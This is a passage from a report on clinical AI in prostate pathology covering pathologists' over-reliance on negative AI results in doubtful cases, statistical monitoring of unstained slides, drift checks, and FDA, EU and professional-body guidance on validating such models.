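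### Over-reliance in doubtful cases

A wrong answer from the model can do the most damage when a pathologist is unsure about a slide, because they have no firm opinion to check it against. Readers in the lung trial sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong answer from the model, and one pathologist in Articulate Pro delayed an IHC request to see the AI result first.

The Articulate Pro survey suggests that pathologists most value the AI output that is riskiest in doubtful cases. Browning and colleagues surveyed eight pathologists at the end of the study. The pathologists ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis, when it flagged nothing, as its most useful output, and all eight agreed that it didn't generally miss suspicious areas. But when pathologists had locked their own diagnoses first, the AI's negative predictive value (NPV) was only 77% to 83%. Most of the misses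 were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) rather than definite cancer, but ASAP is the kind of case in which a pathologist looks for reassurance.

Pathologists may also not notice that AI is changing their habits, so a laboratory that relies on their impressions could overlook a large change. Only one of the eight agreed that AI might reduce IHC requests, although these requests fell at all three hospitals.

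As a safeguard, pathologists can record their diagnosis, and whether they want IHC, before they see the AI's output. Doing this for every case may be impractical. Hospital C in Articulate Pro abandoned a similar procedure after 11 cases because the data entry and required reviews took too long. Doing it for a random sample of cases would be easier, and would show how often pathologists who wanted IHC decide against it after seeing the AI's output. Browning and colleagues also advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on each slide.

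### Monitoring after the stains stop

If a laboratory stops routinely staining slides that a model calls negative, it can still check those calls by staining a random sample of the slides.

If the laboratory in the example leaves 440 slides unstained each year and then stains a tenth of them as a check, it gets 44 results. Even if none of them showed cancer, up to 6.6% of the unstained slides, or about 29 a year, could still contain it. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 check stains, about two-thirds of the slides left unstained that year. The laboratory could spread these checks over several years, but only if the model, scanner and staining stayed the same. It could also sample more heavily from slides just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

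Testing software on slides with known diagnoses can reveal other problems. According to Albert, the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on software that measures IHC staining and monthly checks on several models, including one for prostate cancer. Rerunning old scans can show that the software has changed, but the laboratory also needs freshly stained slides and recent cases to detect changes in its stain or its patients.

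Matthew Hanna, the Pittsburgh pathologist who chairs the AI committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), explains in Albert's article that sudden failures are usually easy to spot because they affect almost every case. Small changes in reagents or patients are harder to detect. A slow decline on doubtful slides would be even harder to detect, because there are few of these slides and pathologists use immunohistochemistry on only some of them.

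*CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) describes an updated CAP guideline that calls for structured, documented and timely review of cases. A laboratory could use its existing reviews to check the AI by including, in each round, slides that went unstained because of a negative AI result. It should also record pathologists' doubts separately from their IHC orders, because once AI influences the orders, "IHC-dependent" no longer describes the same kind of case.

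### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

US rules are still incomplete. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit and how they should manage AI devices over time. The draft is labeled "Not for Implementation". The FDA put the final version in the lower-priority half of an earlier agenda. Taylor (2026) reported on October 2, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

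The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let companies agree with the agency in advance on future changes to an AI device. A laboratory's results on IHC-dependent slides apply only to the version of the model it tested, so the laboratory should repeat the test after any update that could affect those results. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create specific rules for models developed and used in academic medical centers.

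In the European Union, companies that sell such software need certification under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which requires evidence of clinical performance and follow-up after sale. The AI Act would also require companies to tell users, where appropriate, how well a high-risk system performs for specific groups of people, but its high-risk rules for medical devices had not taken effect by late 2026. As with the TRIPOD+AI checklist, a company could probably meet this requirement by reporting results by age and sex alone.

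American professional bodies put much of the responsibility for evaluating AI on the laboratory. In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) noted that pathology laboratories had no formal guidelines for validating machine learning systems, and proposed recommendations. Albert reports that laboratories must still do their own full validation, even for a product the FDA has cleared. The CAP's AI committee planned to submit a guide to the whole process for publication in 2026. In February, the college told Congress that local pathologists need to evaluate how AI systems perform, according to CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026).

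The Digital Pathology Association published its own recommendations in 2026. Their lead author, Nathan Silberman, says in an interview with Allerton (2026), *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, that laboratories should validate the scanner and the AI separately and demand stronger evidence for riskier uses. A tool that highlights areas for a pathologist to examine needs less evidence than one that makes a diagnosis by itself. Neither Albert nor Allerton mentions a minimum number of difficult cases, so a laboratory that wants to skip IHC has to set that number itself.
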